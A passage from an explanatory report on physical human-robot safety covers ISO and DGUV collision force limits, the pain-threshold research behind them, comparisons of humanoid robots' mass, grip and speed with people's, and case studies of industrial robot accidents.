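The estimated force of 1,250 N is almost four and a half times the 280 N limit. It is only a rough indication, because it assumes that the chest compresses by 5 cm, and real tissue probably does not behave like a simple spring over that distance. Padding on the robot would lower the force, but it would have to cut it by more than three quarters to meet the limit.

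The same model shows why a person's strength plays no part in the first blow. The force peaks after a quarter of the spring's natural cycle:

t = (π/2) × √(m_R m_H / (k (m_R + m_H)))

This comes to about 0.03 seconds for the 10 kg arm and 0.05 seconds for the 90 kg robot. A startled person takes roughly 0.2 seconds to start reacting, so the worst of the impact is over before their muscles can respond.

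The two collisions have the same peak force but differ in how much they move the person. At its permitted speed, each robot puts about 1.6 joules into the chest, roughly the energy of a cricket ball dropped from one metre. The remaining energy is motion shared with the person, about 0.4 joules for the light arm and 3.5 joules for the heavy robot. With the heavy robot, the person is already moving backwards at 0.23 m/s at the moment of peak force. Someone steady on their feet takes a step back, but an older person standing near the top of a staircase may not be able to, and the formula does not account for falls.

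### How much of a robot counts

The effective mass is the hardest quantity in the formula to pin down. ISO offers a simple estimate:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

where M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the mass of whatever it carries. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 10 kg, as in the example. If it picks up a 5 kg part, its effective mass rises to 15 kg and its permitted speed against the chest falls from 0.63 to 0.54 m/s.

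The effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. An arm that strikes end-on, with its joints in line, has a higher effective mass than one that strikes sideways and can fold at the elbow. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating the mass for each posture and direction from a model of the arm. They report that ISO's estimate is often too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it is too low, and then the robot may hit harder than the designer intended. Their calculation requires an accurate model of the arm, and a changing payload can make the model inaccurate.

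For a walking robot, the simple estimate would count half of the 90 kg. This raises the permitted speed only from 0.34 to 0.38 m/s, because the person is the lighter of the two and moves away more readily. The estimate also ignores legs that keep driving the robot forwards during the collision, since its derivation assumes that nothing pushes on either mass.

The human masses are estimates too. An average man's forearm has a mass of about 1.4 kg, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh is about 9.8 kg, but ISO uses 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away from a blow.

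### When the person has nowhere to go

The formula never gives a speed limit below 0.28 m/s for a brief blow to the chest, however heavy the robot is. This is reasonable only if the person is free to be pushed away, because the tissue absorbs less of the blow when the person can move more.

A person with their back to a wall cannot move. In the model this is like giving them an infinite mass, so that 1/m_H disappears:

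v = F / √(k × m_R)

When a person is clamped and cannot recoil, all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. Zanella and colleagues object that ISO does not treat this case separately. Its method lowers the force limit for clamping, from 280 N to 140 N at the chest, but otherwise assumes the person can still recoil. The table shows the difference for the chest.

| Calculation | 10 kg effective mass | 90 kg effective mass |
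|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil, 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Clamped, 140 N, but calculated as if free to recoil | 0.31 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Clamped, 140 N, and unable to move | 0.28 m/s | 0.09 m/s |

At the chest, the omission makes little difference for the light arm but almost doubles the permitted speed for the heavy robot. It also matters for light body parts, because the formula assumes they recoil a lot. For a 10 kg robot arm and the clamping limit of 160 N, the permitted speed at the forearm is 0.62 m/s if the forearm can move and 0.25 m/s if it cannot. A robot arm that trapped a forearm against a table at the higher speed would exert a peak force of about 390 N.

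Testing partly makes up for this. DGUV has inspectors drive the robot into a measuring device that contains a spring and must be fixed in place, even when they are testing blows in free space. A fixed device cannot recoil, so it behaves like the trapped person. The 390 N blow would fail, because DGUV allows a short peak during clamping to reach only the impact limit, which is 320 N for the forearm. A designer who relied only on the formula would miss the problem, as would an inspector who tested the wrong spot.

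After the first peak in force, the robot's motors determine how hard it keeps pressing. The controller must keep that force at or below the clamping limit. For the chest the limit is 140 N, which may still be more than a frail person can push away, but the limit does not require the person to do so. Instead, DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. It also says that if designers cannot prevent clamping altogether, it should affect only the arms and hands.

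ISO's 2016 specification has a similar clause. During collaborative work, a person must be able to stop the robot at any time "by a single action" or have a clear way out. Examples include using an enabling device, pressing an emergency stop and, on robots with this feature, stopping the arm by hand. Stopping the arm by hand comes close to overpowering the robot, but the clause doesn't specify how hard the person might have to push. Breaking free is therefore still part of the method, though the person can use a switch instead of strength.

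### Who the limits leave out

The limits fit some bodies better than others. The Mainz volunteers were healthy, of working age and willing to undergo mild pain. Muttray and colleagues did not exclude people for having little fear of pain, and some people declined to take part because they feared it. The team thought this acceptable because people who work with robots are probably less fearful too. They left the difference between men and women to ISO's committee, which chose one set of limits for everyone.

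ISO's robot standards cover working adults, so leaving out children and people over 66 fits their scope. The 2016 specification does not apply outside industry, although ISO says its safety principles can be useful there. It becomes a problem if a company quotes the same numbers for a robot in a kitchen or a care home. Muttray and colleagues said the results do not readily transfer to a group that includes people who have brittle bones or take blood thinners.

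People in the experiments could also free themselves easily. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes later tests at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg that used the same clamping machine as the Mainz team. Volunteers held a three-position switch, and pressing it fully made the tip spring back immediately. Being held at the limit for a minute without a switch is a different experience. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards pay little attention to prolonged contact, which can strain joints and muscles without exceeding a collision limit.

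### What newer measurements found

Doubts about the evidence predate the specification. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), funded *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, which Controls, Drives & Automation's *Collaborative robot machine safety developments* dates to 2012. The study examined the evidence for the force limits in the draft specification, the reliability of the methods for testing them, and whether the approach was likely to protect people adequately. It also considered human behaviour, equipment failures, and whether protective clothing could prevent collision injuries. The draft could not yet use the Mainz team's final results, which were reported two years later.

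Behrens and Pliske, funded by the German insurers, have made the most direct check on the limits. Between 2015 and 2019 they ran three studies in which they clamped volunteers and hit them. They delivered the blows with a pendulum of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg, raising its speed in small steps until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not tense their muscles in anticipation.

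The table compares the impact limits with the force at which three quarters of these volunteers had felt slight pain from a blunt blow.

| Place struck | Impact limit in the 2016 specification | Behrens and Pliske |
|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 80 N |
| Forearm muscle | 320 N | 170 N |
| Back of the weaker hand | 280 N | 250 N |
| Index fingertip, weaker hand | 280 N | 410 N |
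| Shin | 260 N | 270 N |
| Chewing muscle | 65 N | 70 N |

The existing limits look about right for the shin and face and strict for the fingertips, but far too high for the trunk if the aim is to avoid pain. The highest pain threshold measured at the breastbone was 240 N, so a blow at the 280 N limit would have hurt everyone tested. The factor of two between blows and squeezes also doesn't fit every body part. People tolerated only 1.2 times as much force in a blow as in a squeeze at the breastbone, but about 2.6 times as much at the fingertips.

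With a force limit of 110 N rather than 280 N, the 10 kg arm in the worked example could move at 0.25 m/s instead of 0.63 m/s, and the 90 kg robot at 0.13 m/s instead of 0.34 m/s.

The team's doctors refused to allow any tests on the neck muscles, because a blow there could affect nearby nerves and make the volunteer faint. Behrens and Pliske instead used the results for the cheek to estimate an impact limit of 80 N, while the specification permits 300 N. DGUV's advice to keep the neck out of the robot's reach is therefore more important than the limit in the table.

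The pressure limits are also in dispute. When Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz clamping tests, their forces were fairly close to the originals, but their pressures were much lower over soft tissue. For the abdomen they found 40 N/cm², against 140 N/cm² in the specification. They cite a South Korean study with similar results, do not believe the Mainz pressures represent people's actual pain thresholds, and recommend replacing them. The Mainz team had acknowledged that the film had no sensors at the corners of the tip, where much of the load fell, so they had to calculate the pressure there. A later paper, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, limits the use of the Mainz pressures to cases where a fairly sharp part clamps the body.

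### How the limits' defenders reply

Supporters of the limits can reasonably answer part of this by arguing that the limits are cautious. The Robotic Industries Association's *Testing Methods for Power & Force Limited Collaborative Applications* (2018) notes that the force limits come from research on minor injuries, and that higher values might also avoid pain or injury. Zanella and colleagues likewise regard pain as a cautious criterion, because it starts before injury does. Behrens and Pliske's own tests support the view that a slightly painful blow is well below the level that injures, since no volunteer needed a payment from the study's insurer in four years.

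The reply works for injury but not for pain. According to *A Statistical Model*, the specification does not allow unintended contact to load the body beyond the onset of pain. The chest limit fails that criterion, at least for the people Behrens and Pliske tested. DGUV describes a looser rule, under which the risk assessment determines whether the threshold is the onset of pain or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. It would help if ISO said plainly which of the two the force limits are meant to prevent.

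Limits based on injury alone would not be enough to decide how hard a robot may hit or press a person. Some researchers propose limits on the energy that a robot can transfer, and some controllers already enforce them. But Zanella and colleagues explain that the injury data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These sources provide a lot of information about skull fractures but little about bruises.

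ISO wrote in the introduction to the 2016 specification that it expected the limits to change. DGUV reports that the standards committees have the newer results and will take them into account in the next revision. But according to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the 2016 limits unchanged. In ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), they appear in Annex M, which ISO labels "informative", meaning that it gives guidance, not requirements. The main text has its own clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying the limits. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that Britain's HSE announced in June 2026 that it would develop guidance on collaborative robots with government and industry partners.

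### Contacts that nobody planned for

Designers have to predict a contact before they can apply a limit to it. DGUV lists situations for them to consider, including a worker who reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch, picks up a falling part or tries to clear a fault. For each one, the designer works out which body part the robot could hit and where it could trap someone. A hand between the gripper and the table is easy to foresee. It is harder to foresee a colleague crouching beside the table to look for a dropped screw, with their face where the designer expected a thigh. The limit is 65 N for the face and 440 N for the thigh.

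A robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit has to stay within the limits for the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated the resulting speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg by ISO's estimate. It could move at 0.15 m/s if clamping were impossible and 0.10 m/s if clamping were possible. When they assumed that the robot could hit only a chest that was free to recoil, and used a more exact effective mass, the average limit was about 1.5 m/s. The commercial value of such a robot therefore depends heavily on ruling out contact with the head, and on that assumption remaining true in use.

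The v in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so the person's own movement counts too. If someone walks at 1 m/s towards the 10 kg arm while it moves at its permitted 0.63 m/s, the peak force on the chest is about 730 N by the same calculation, compared with 280 N if the person stands still. RIA's test method leaves out forces due to human motion. This is somewhat reasonable, since people can also walk into walls, and we don't consider walls unsafe for that reason. But a person who trips towards a moving arm gets less protection than the table of limits implies.

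Finally, the limits hold only if the controller enforces them. DGUV requires the safety functions that monitor force and speed to meet performance level d, and it does not let inspectors count an ordinary software setting that happens to slow the arm. If a fault doubles the robot's speed, the peak force doubles too, and the person can do nothing about it in the 0.03 seconds available. A new program, a heavier part, a sharper gripper or worn brakes can also take a robot over a limit that it met when it was installed, so DGUV recommends inspecting it every year and measuring the forces again after any modification.

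## How do today's humanoid robots compare with people in strength, speed and weight?

The contact formula uses only a robot's effective mass and speed. A person's ability to break free of the robot or get away from it depends on the strength, grip, weight and speed of both. Robot makers publish some of these figures, but different makers rarely publish the same ones.

| Robot and maker | Status in late 2026 | Height | Mass | Load | Top speed |
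|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5, Agility Robotics | Announced, with early access due in the first half of 2027 | 1.81 m | 129 kg | 22.7 kg | – |
| Atlas, Boston Dynamics | Marketed to factories | 1.9 m | 90 kg | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg one-handed | – |
| H2 Plus, Unitree | Listed by the maker | 1.82 m | 70 kg | 15 kg peak and 7 kg rated for the arm | – |
| H1-2, Unitree | Listed by the maker | 1.78 m | 70 kg | – | – |
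| H1, Unitree | Listed by the maker | 1.80 m | 47 kg | – | 3.3 m/s |
| NEO, 1X | Open for orders with a deposit | 1.68 m | 30 kg | Lifts 70 kg, carries 25 kg, 8 kg per arm | 6.2 m/s |
| "Superman", Unitree | Shown in a company video | – | – | – | 12.66 m/s |

The Digit 5 row comes from 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the same weight in pounds. The figures for Atlas are from Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), a sales sheet, and those for NEO are from 1X's product page, *NEO*. Unitree, a Chinese maker, publishes specifications for the H2 Plus and both H1 models. The "Superman" speed comes from Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

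The table leaves out Tesla's Optimus and the robots of Figure, a Californian company, to avoid using old or second-hand numbers. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) reports that Tesla now builds several hundred Optimus robots a week, and relays a report that their hands break. A month later, Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) put the first customer deliveries more than a year away.

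Nearly everything in the table is a maker's claim about its own product, and Unitree warns that its figures vary with the situation and configuration. Agility has more working experience than most makers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports over 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits worked those hours behind barriers. One of those earlier models weighed about 65 kg. Digit 5 weighs twice as much but carries only about 40% more.

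A promotional video of Unitree's H2-X shows the robot fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off someone trapped underneath. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, notes that there is no specification sheet and that the video never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot. The video also gives no force figure to compare with a person's.

### Why payload is a poor guide to strength

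NEO can lift the most, at 70 kg, followed by Atlas at 50 kg and Digit 5 at 22.7 kg. Ranked by mass, the order is exactly the reverse. The makers are probably measuring different things, such as a single lift in one case and a load carried all shift in another, so these figures don't establish that NEO, a 30 kg home robot, is three times as strong as Digit 5, a 129 kg warehouse robot. 1X, which makes NEO, gives three figures for it that differ by a factor of more than eight, depending on whether the robot lifts, carries or holds something in one arm.

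A payload also describes an upward force, often with the arm stretched out, and a person in trouble may be facing a sideways push from close by. Unitree's figures for the H2 Plus allow a rough calculation of the difference. The strongest arm joint has a peak torque (turning force) of 120 N·m, and the arm is 0.69 m long without the hand. The force at distance L from a joint with torque τ is

F = τ / L

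If that joint is the shoulder, a straight arm can exert 120 / 0.69 ≈ 174 N, enough to hold up about 18 kg. Part of that force supports the arm itself, so the result is consistent with the stated peak payload of 15 kg. With the elbow bent and the wrist only 0.3 m from the shoulder, the same motor can produce 400 N, provided the other joints can transmit that force. An arm that Unitree rates at 7 kg could then exert more than two and a half times the 150 N cap of 2006.

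### Who wins a pushing match

On level ground, nobody can push sideways harder than the friction under their feet allows, and the same goes for a walking robot. If μ is the coefficient of friction between foot and floor, m the mass and g gravity, the ceiling is

F = μ m g

The next table uses μ = 0.6, a reasonable value for a shoe on a dry floor.

| | Mass | Greatest possible sideways push |
|---|---|---|
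| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 760 N |
| Atlas | 90 kg | 530 N |
| H2 Plus | 70 kg | 410 N |
| Average adult | 70 kg | 410 N |
| Small, frail adult | 50 kg | 290 N |
| H1 | 47 kg | 280 N |
| NEO | 30 kg | 180 N |
| Child of about six | 20 kg | 120 N |

People push with much less than their maximum force because they have to lean into the push without toppling. The US military's design standard, MIL-STD-1472, lets designers count on about 200 N from a man pushing with his whole body on a floor with medium grip, or about 500 N if he can brace himself against something solid. A wall behind someone makes a collision with a robot worse, but bracing against it can also help them push the robot away if they have room to straighten their arms.

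Like people, robots have to lean to push, and the specification sheets for Atlas, H2 Plus and NEO don't give a pushing force. Still, the limit set by floor friction is enough to settle some cases. NEO cannot steadily push with more than about 180 N on this floor, however strong its motors are, so an average man should be able to hold his ground against it. A small child cannot hold back any robot in the table that pushes at close to its own friction limit, because a 20 kg child slides and strength makes little difference.

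Payload matters once the robot can lift the person, because someone whose feet are off the floor can't use friction with it to push back. A six-year-old is within the stated lifting capacity of Digit 5, Atlas and NEO. An average adult is at NEO's stated limit and above the other two robots' limits, and a struggling person is much harder to lift than a box of the same weight.

### Grip, and how long it lasts

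Breaking free usually means getting out of a grip. Human grip strength is unusually well measured because doctors use it as a sign of frailty. Dodds and colleagues (2014), in *Grip strength across the life course*, pooled twelve British studies and found that the typical man's grip peaks in his thirties at 51 kg of force (500 N), and the typical woman's peaks at 31 kg (about 300 N). They called a grip weak if it was far below the average peak for the person's sex, meaning below roughly 27 kg for men and 16 kg for women. By age 80, about a quarter of people had a weak grip. Ten-year-olds manage around 16 or 17 kg, and five-year-olds about half that.

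Unitree lists a grip force of 150 N for the optional five-fingered hand on the H2 Plus. That is 30% of a typical young man's grip and half of a young woman's. It is about equal to the threshold for weak grip in women and nearly twice the grip of a five-year-old. These comparisons are approximate because makers may not measure grip the way doctors do.

To pull a wrist out of such a hand, a person has to overcome friction on both sides, which takes about 2 × μ × 150 N. With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 between skin and a rubbery palm, that is 150 N. The man in the military standard can pull about 200 N and would get out. A weaker adult might not get out with a steady pull, though a sudden jerk using their body weight produces more force. A 20 kg child would slide towards the robot before the wrist came free. If the fingers close right round the wrist and hook behind the hand, friction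 matters less, and the 30 kg (about 300 N) that Unitree says the hand can hold is a better guide to the force needed.

It may be easier to escape a robot's grip by peeling its fingers back one by one. Unitree gives a force of only 20 N for each fingertip, about the weight of 2 kg, so even an older child with a free hand might manage it. This works only if the finger gives way when pushed harder than its motor can resist. High-friction gears can stay locked until they break.

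Robots also get weaker during sustained effort, because their motors heat up. Atlas can lift 50 kg briefly but only 30 kg continuously, and the H2 Plus's arm capacity falls from 15 kg to 7 kg. But robots can sustain this lower level for much longer than people can sustain hard effort. A person gripping or pushing as hard as possible fades within a minute or so, while the H2 Plus runs for about three hours on a battery. Atlas runs for two hours of heavy lifting and then changes its own battery in three minutes. So a person who resists a robot for the first few seconds may then face less force, but can't expect to outlast it.

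Someone held by a stronger person can get free by hurting or startling that person. A robot doesn't feel pain, so kicking it won't make it let go unless its designers have programmed it to release on unexpected contact. A kick might knock the robot off balance, but that wouldn't necessarily help someone it is holding.

### A light hand moving fast

1X lists NEO's hand speed as 8.0 m/s. At that speed, a hand covers half a metre in about 0.06 seconds. Sprinters waiting for the gun take around 0.15 seconds to start moving, and someone who isn't expecting anything takes longer, so a person half a metre away couldn't dodge the hand.

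Strength is also irrelevant to how much it hurts. Suppose the hand has an effective mass of 1 kg, which is an assumption, and hits a person's chest with no padding in between. With the chest values used earlier (a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg), the peak force is

F = 8 × √(25,000 × 1 × 40 / 41) ≈ 1,250 N

This is the same force as in the earlier example of a 90 kg robot walking into someone at 1.5 m/s. To stay within the 280 N limit, the hand would have to slow to 1.8 m/s. NEO's soft covering would reduce the force, and 1X presumably doesn't let the hands reach full speed near people. Still, NEO might hit as hard as a robot three times its mass, even though an average man could hold it back in a pushing match.

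### Robots on the running track

In 2025, almost any jogger could have beaten a humanoid robot over a long distance. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that only 6 of 21 robots finished the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoids that year, the fastest in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a robot built by the phone maker Honor, ran the same distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating on its own. Another Honor robot, under remote control, took 48 minutes and 19 seconds. In the race for people held alongside, the fastest man took 1 hour, 7 minutes and 47 seconds, and the fastest woman 1 hour, 18 minutes and 6 seconds.

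A model called Tiangong Ultra then set records over shorter distances in August at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the times. The speeds below are averages over each distance.

| Distance | Robot | Human men's record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s (11.6 m/s) | 9.58 s (10.4 m/s) |
| 400 m | 38.15 s (10.5 m/s) | 43.03 s (9.3 m/s) |
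| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.6 s (10.6 m/s) | 3 min 26 s (7.3 m/s) |
| Half-marathon (Lightning) | 50 min 26 s (7.0 m/s) | 57 min 20 s (6.1 m/s) |

The best human runners are almost a third slower over 1,500 m than over 100 m, while the robots were less than a tenth slower. The robots' lead therefore grows with distance, and a person's best chance of outrunning one is in the first few metres. The robots have also improved very quickly. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*, the winning time over 1,500 m a year earlier was 6 minutes and 34.4 seconds, which a keen amateur can beat.

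These performances were real and publicly timed, but the machines were specialized. Robotics analyst Scott Walter told Live Science that they were "barely humanoid". To save weight, their builders had removed joints from the arms, hips and ankles and left off the hands. Walter said the robots could accelerate in a straight line but could not stop without crashing. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes the 100 m champion and several others hitting a padded barrier after the finish, and staff carrying almost all the runners away on stretchers. Near the end of the half-marathon, the robot Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and people had to help it up.

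The robots that are fast enough to outrun any person therefore can't hold one. No robot shown at these events combined record speed, strong hands and the ability to stop where it should, though NEO's specifications already combine hands with a running speed of 6.2 m/s. At that speed, it would cover 100 m in about 16 seconds, which many fit young adults can match but most older people can't.

### What a record means in a room

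A course record is a top speed held over a long distance, and rooms are short. Suppose someone is 3 m from an open door and a robot starts moving towards the same door from 2 m behind them. A fit person might take half a second to react and another 1.2 seconds to get out. To arrive at the same moment, the robot must cover 5 m in 1.7 seconds from a standing start. With steady acceleration a over distance d and time t,

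a = 2d / t² = 10 / 1.7² ≈ 3.5 m/s²

The robot would be moving at nearly 6 m/s when it reached the door. Friction allows this much acceleration, though a cluttered room would slow the robot. The spec sheets for Atlas, H2 Plus and NEO don't list acceleration, and it can't be worked out from a half-marathon time.

A person using a walking frame at 0.5 m/s takes 6.5 seconds to make the same escape. The robot then needs to average less than 0.8 m/s, which is below NEO's ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s. Walking robots could move this fast long before any of them set a speed record.

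A chase is also unlikely. A robot is more likely to walk or fall into someone in its path, and a faster robot gives that person less time to react. Someone who notices a robot 2 m away has 1.4 seconds to step aside if it is walking at 1.4 m/s. That falls to 0.3 seconds at NEO's top speed and to 0.17 seconds at the average speed of the 100 m record, which is barely enough time to begin moving. Being unable to stop, as the sprinters were at the finish, makes this kind of accident worse.

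### Which robots exceed which people

A robot moving at walking speed can hit a person harder than the 2016 limits permit. If the robot's whole mass is counted, the speed limit for contact with the chest is 0.43 m/s for NEO and 0.32 m/s for Digit 5, compared with a normal walking pace of about 1.4 m/s. Padding narrows the gap. A person who walks into someone in a corridor would also exceed the limit, usually without hurting anybody. A healthy adult can probably take a bump from a padded 30 kg robot, but a 129 kg robot is much more likely to knock a frail person over.

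People differ more sharply in whether they could break free from a robot. An average man on a dry floor can probably hold off NEO and pull his wrist out of the hand Unitree lists, but he could not hold off Digit 5 or Atlas if it leaned on him with anything near its full weight. Many women and most older people would be barely able or just unable to break free even from the lighter robots. A small child could not break free from any robot here whose mass is known, including the 47 kg H1.

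A fit adult can outrun the H1 at its listed speed of 3.3 m/s and may or may not be able to outrun NEO, but cannot, on a straight track, outrun the robots built for racing. Someone who walks slowly cannot outpace any of these robots that can walk at an ordinary human pace.

The H2 Plus comes with a remote emergency stop, so a person who has the button within reach needs little strength to stop the robot. Holding its arm still would take much more, because the arm can exert 170 to 400 N. A note under Unitree's specifications calls the robot extremely powerful and asks users to keep people at a safe distance.

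Robots have therefore surpassed different people at different times. They did not outrun the best long-distance runners until 2026, and a strong adult can still expect to outpush the lightest humanoids. Children and frail adults never had that advantage over a full-sized humanoid. Even the robot that Musk announced in 2021 was meant to lift about three times the weight of a six-year-old.

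## Could strength or speed have saved the people injured by robots?

Greater strength or speed probably would not have saved the people injured in most of the accidents that investigators have described. The robots were mainly industrial machines, and they usually trapped people or hit them without warning. Many of the victims had walked up to a robot they expected to stay still, often to clear a jam or clean a sensor. Cutting the power first would probably have helped them.

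### What people were doing when the robot moved

The fullest count of deaths is for the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot played a part. In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person.

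Layne attributed 25 of the deaths to people being caught in running machinery and only five to people being struck by something. Trapped people are the most likely to need strength, but the study doesn't report how long the victims survived after being caught, so we can't tell how many had a chance to push back.

Thirty-four of the 41 robots were fixed in place and could not have followed anyone who walked away, but the victims were already within reach. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths name the job, and in 12 it was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People may be tempted to do such short, unplanned jobs without shutting everything down.

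Studies from other countries differ in the share of accidents they classify under maintenance. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, and classified 43% of them under maintenance. *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (Umbreit, 2019) classified 10% of 52 severe accidents in Germany from 2009 to 2016 under maintenance and cleaning, and 77% under production or faults.

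Much of the disagreement is about how to classify accidents. Layne counts unjamming a robot as maintenance. Lee and colleagues put 46% of the Korean accidents under "operation", but their examples are people removing debris without stopping the robot properly, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Umbreit (2021) is clearer about the German cases, reporting in *Industrierobotik* that more than three quarters of accidents at robot installations from 2010 to 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault.

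The Japanese evidence is similar. *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) found that accidents most often happened because people entered the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. JISHA, the country's industrial safety association, still reported about 30 robot accidents a year in its 2017 manual for people who design robot systems, *機能安全活用実践マニュアル 産業用ロボットシステム編*. In more than half of them, a robot or its equipment caught, crushed or hit someone.

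Eurogip's *Prévention dans le domaine de la robotique collaborative à l'international* summarises a study of 31 accidents in France between 1997 and 2010. Machine operators accounted for 65% of the cases and maintenance staff for 35%. About a quarter of the accidents were fatal, which suggests that the database mostly contains serious cases. Eurogip attributes most of the accidents to failures in the protection around the robot, such as guards that people had bypassed, misused or installed badly.

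### Injuries that people survived

Looking only at deaths would understate any protection from strength or speed, since deaths include only cases in which nothing worked. The largest set of less serious injuries comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 claims by searching for keywords and having three people review each match. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or had at most seven days off. One claim was for a death, and six were for permanent total disability.

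Overpowering the robot would not have prevented many of these injuries. In 114 claims the worker fell, slipped or tripped, and in another 180 the worker strained something, typically by lifting, pushing or pulling. The robot had no power in at least 202 claims. In 165 claims the worker bumped into an object or equipment.

That leaves 301 people who were struck and 144 who were caught or squeezed. Some of the 144 may well have pulled themselves free, but the claim descriptions are only one to three sentences long, too short to show how many did.

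*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. A strong hand can be crushed as easily as a weak one, and a closing gripper leaves very little time to pull away.

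The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. Speed probably matters more here. A person can step out of the way of an approaching vehicle if they notice it in time and aren't standing in a narrow aisle.

Trying to stop a robot can cause an injury. In one of the Ohio claims, a worker reached underneath an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the vehicle moved and ran over his hand. Pressing a switch takes hardly any strength, but he had to put his hand in front of a wheel to reach it.

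### Five accidents in detail

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, went to fetch parts by hand at a Ford plant in Michigan because the automated inventory system had a fault. He had climbed to the third level of a storage rack when the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind and killed him instantly, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026). Layne adds that the machine kept working and that nobody found him for half an hour.

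A rough calculation shows how little strength could have done. The vehicle's speed isn't reported, so suppose it was moving at 1 m/s with its motor off. To stop a mass m moving at speed v within a distance d, a person has to supply

F = m v² / (2d) = 1,000 × 1² / (2 × 0.1) = 5,000 N

if the distance is 10 cm. That is ten times the push that designers can expect from a man braced against something solid, and a running motor would add to it.

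Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot. Unhooking a section of the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but he jumped over it. Posch writes that he then accidentally activated the robot, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues had the strength to stop the machine, but they didn't know the controls or that opening the fence would shut it off.

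In 1984, an operator at an American die-casting plant climbed over a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, bypassing the interlocked entrance. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC, 1985) reported that neither he nor the other workers seemed to have recognised that the robot and the pole could trap someone. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* says he had 15 years of experience in die casting and had received a week of robot training three weeks before the accident.

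The CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, although Williams had died five years earlier. Perhaps officials hadn't heard of his case, or thought of the Ford machine as storage equipment.

The fourth victim survived. *Schwere Kopfverletzung durch Roboter*, an accident report from the German insurer BG ETEM, describes an operator who saw an error message, stopped the machine, opened the guard door and cleared the fault. The robot then started by itself and hit him on the head, leaving him with bruises, grazes and cuts. The open door should have kept the robot from moving, but someone had bypassed the safety circuits.

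The last case involved a mobile robot. Layne describes a worker who was trying to remove a piece of debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker.

The table gives a judgement on each of the four abilities. The accounts are short, so some of these judgements are less certain than they look.

| Accident | Withstand it? | Break free? | Get away? | Stop the machine? |
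|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford plant, 1979 | No | No, he died at once | Very unlikely, high on a rack with the machine behind him | Only by switching it off before he climbed |
| Japanese plant, 1981 | No | Very unlikely | Very unlikely once the arm moved | Colleagues could have, but perhaps too late |
| Die-casting plant, 1984 | No | Very unlikely against a hydraulic robot | Only if he had recognised the trap | Yes, by entering through the interlocked gate |
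| German production machine | Yes, with a head injury | Not needed | Unlikely without warning | He thought he already had |
| Laser-guided forklift | No | Unlikely | Unlikely from so close | Probably, by isolating the power first |

The German operator is the only one who was saved by his body's ability to withstand the blow, and he was probably lucky. He had also been more careful than the men who climbed over the barriers. His accident shows that a person's ability to stop a robot depends on hardware they can't check by looking at it.

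### The people who got away

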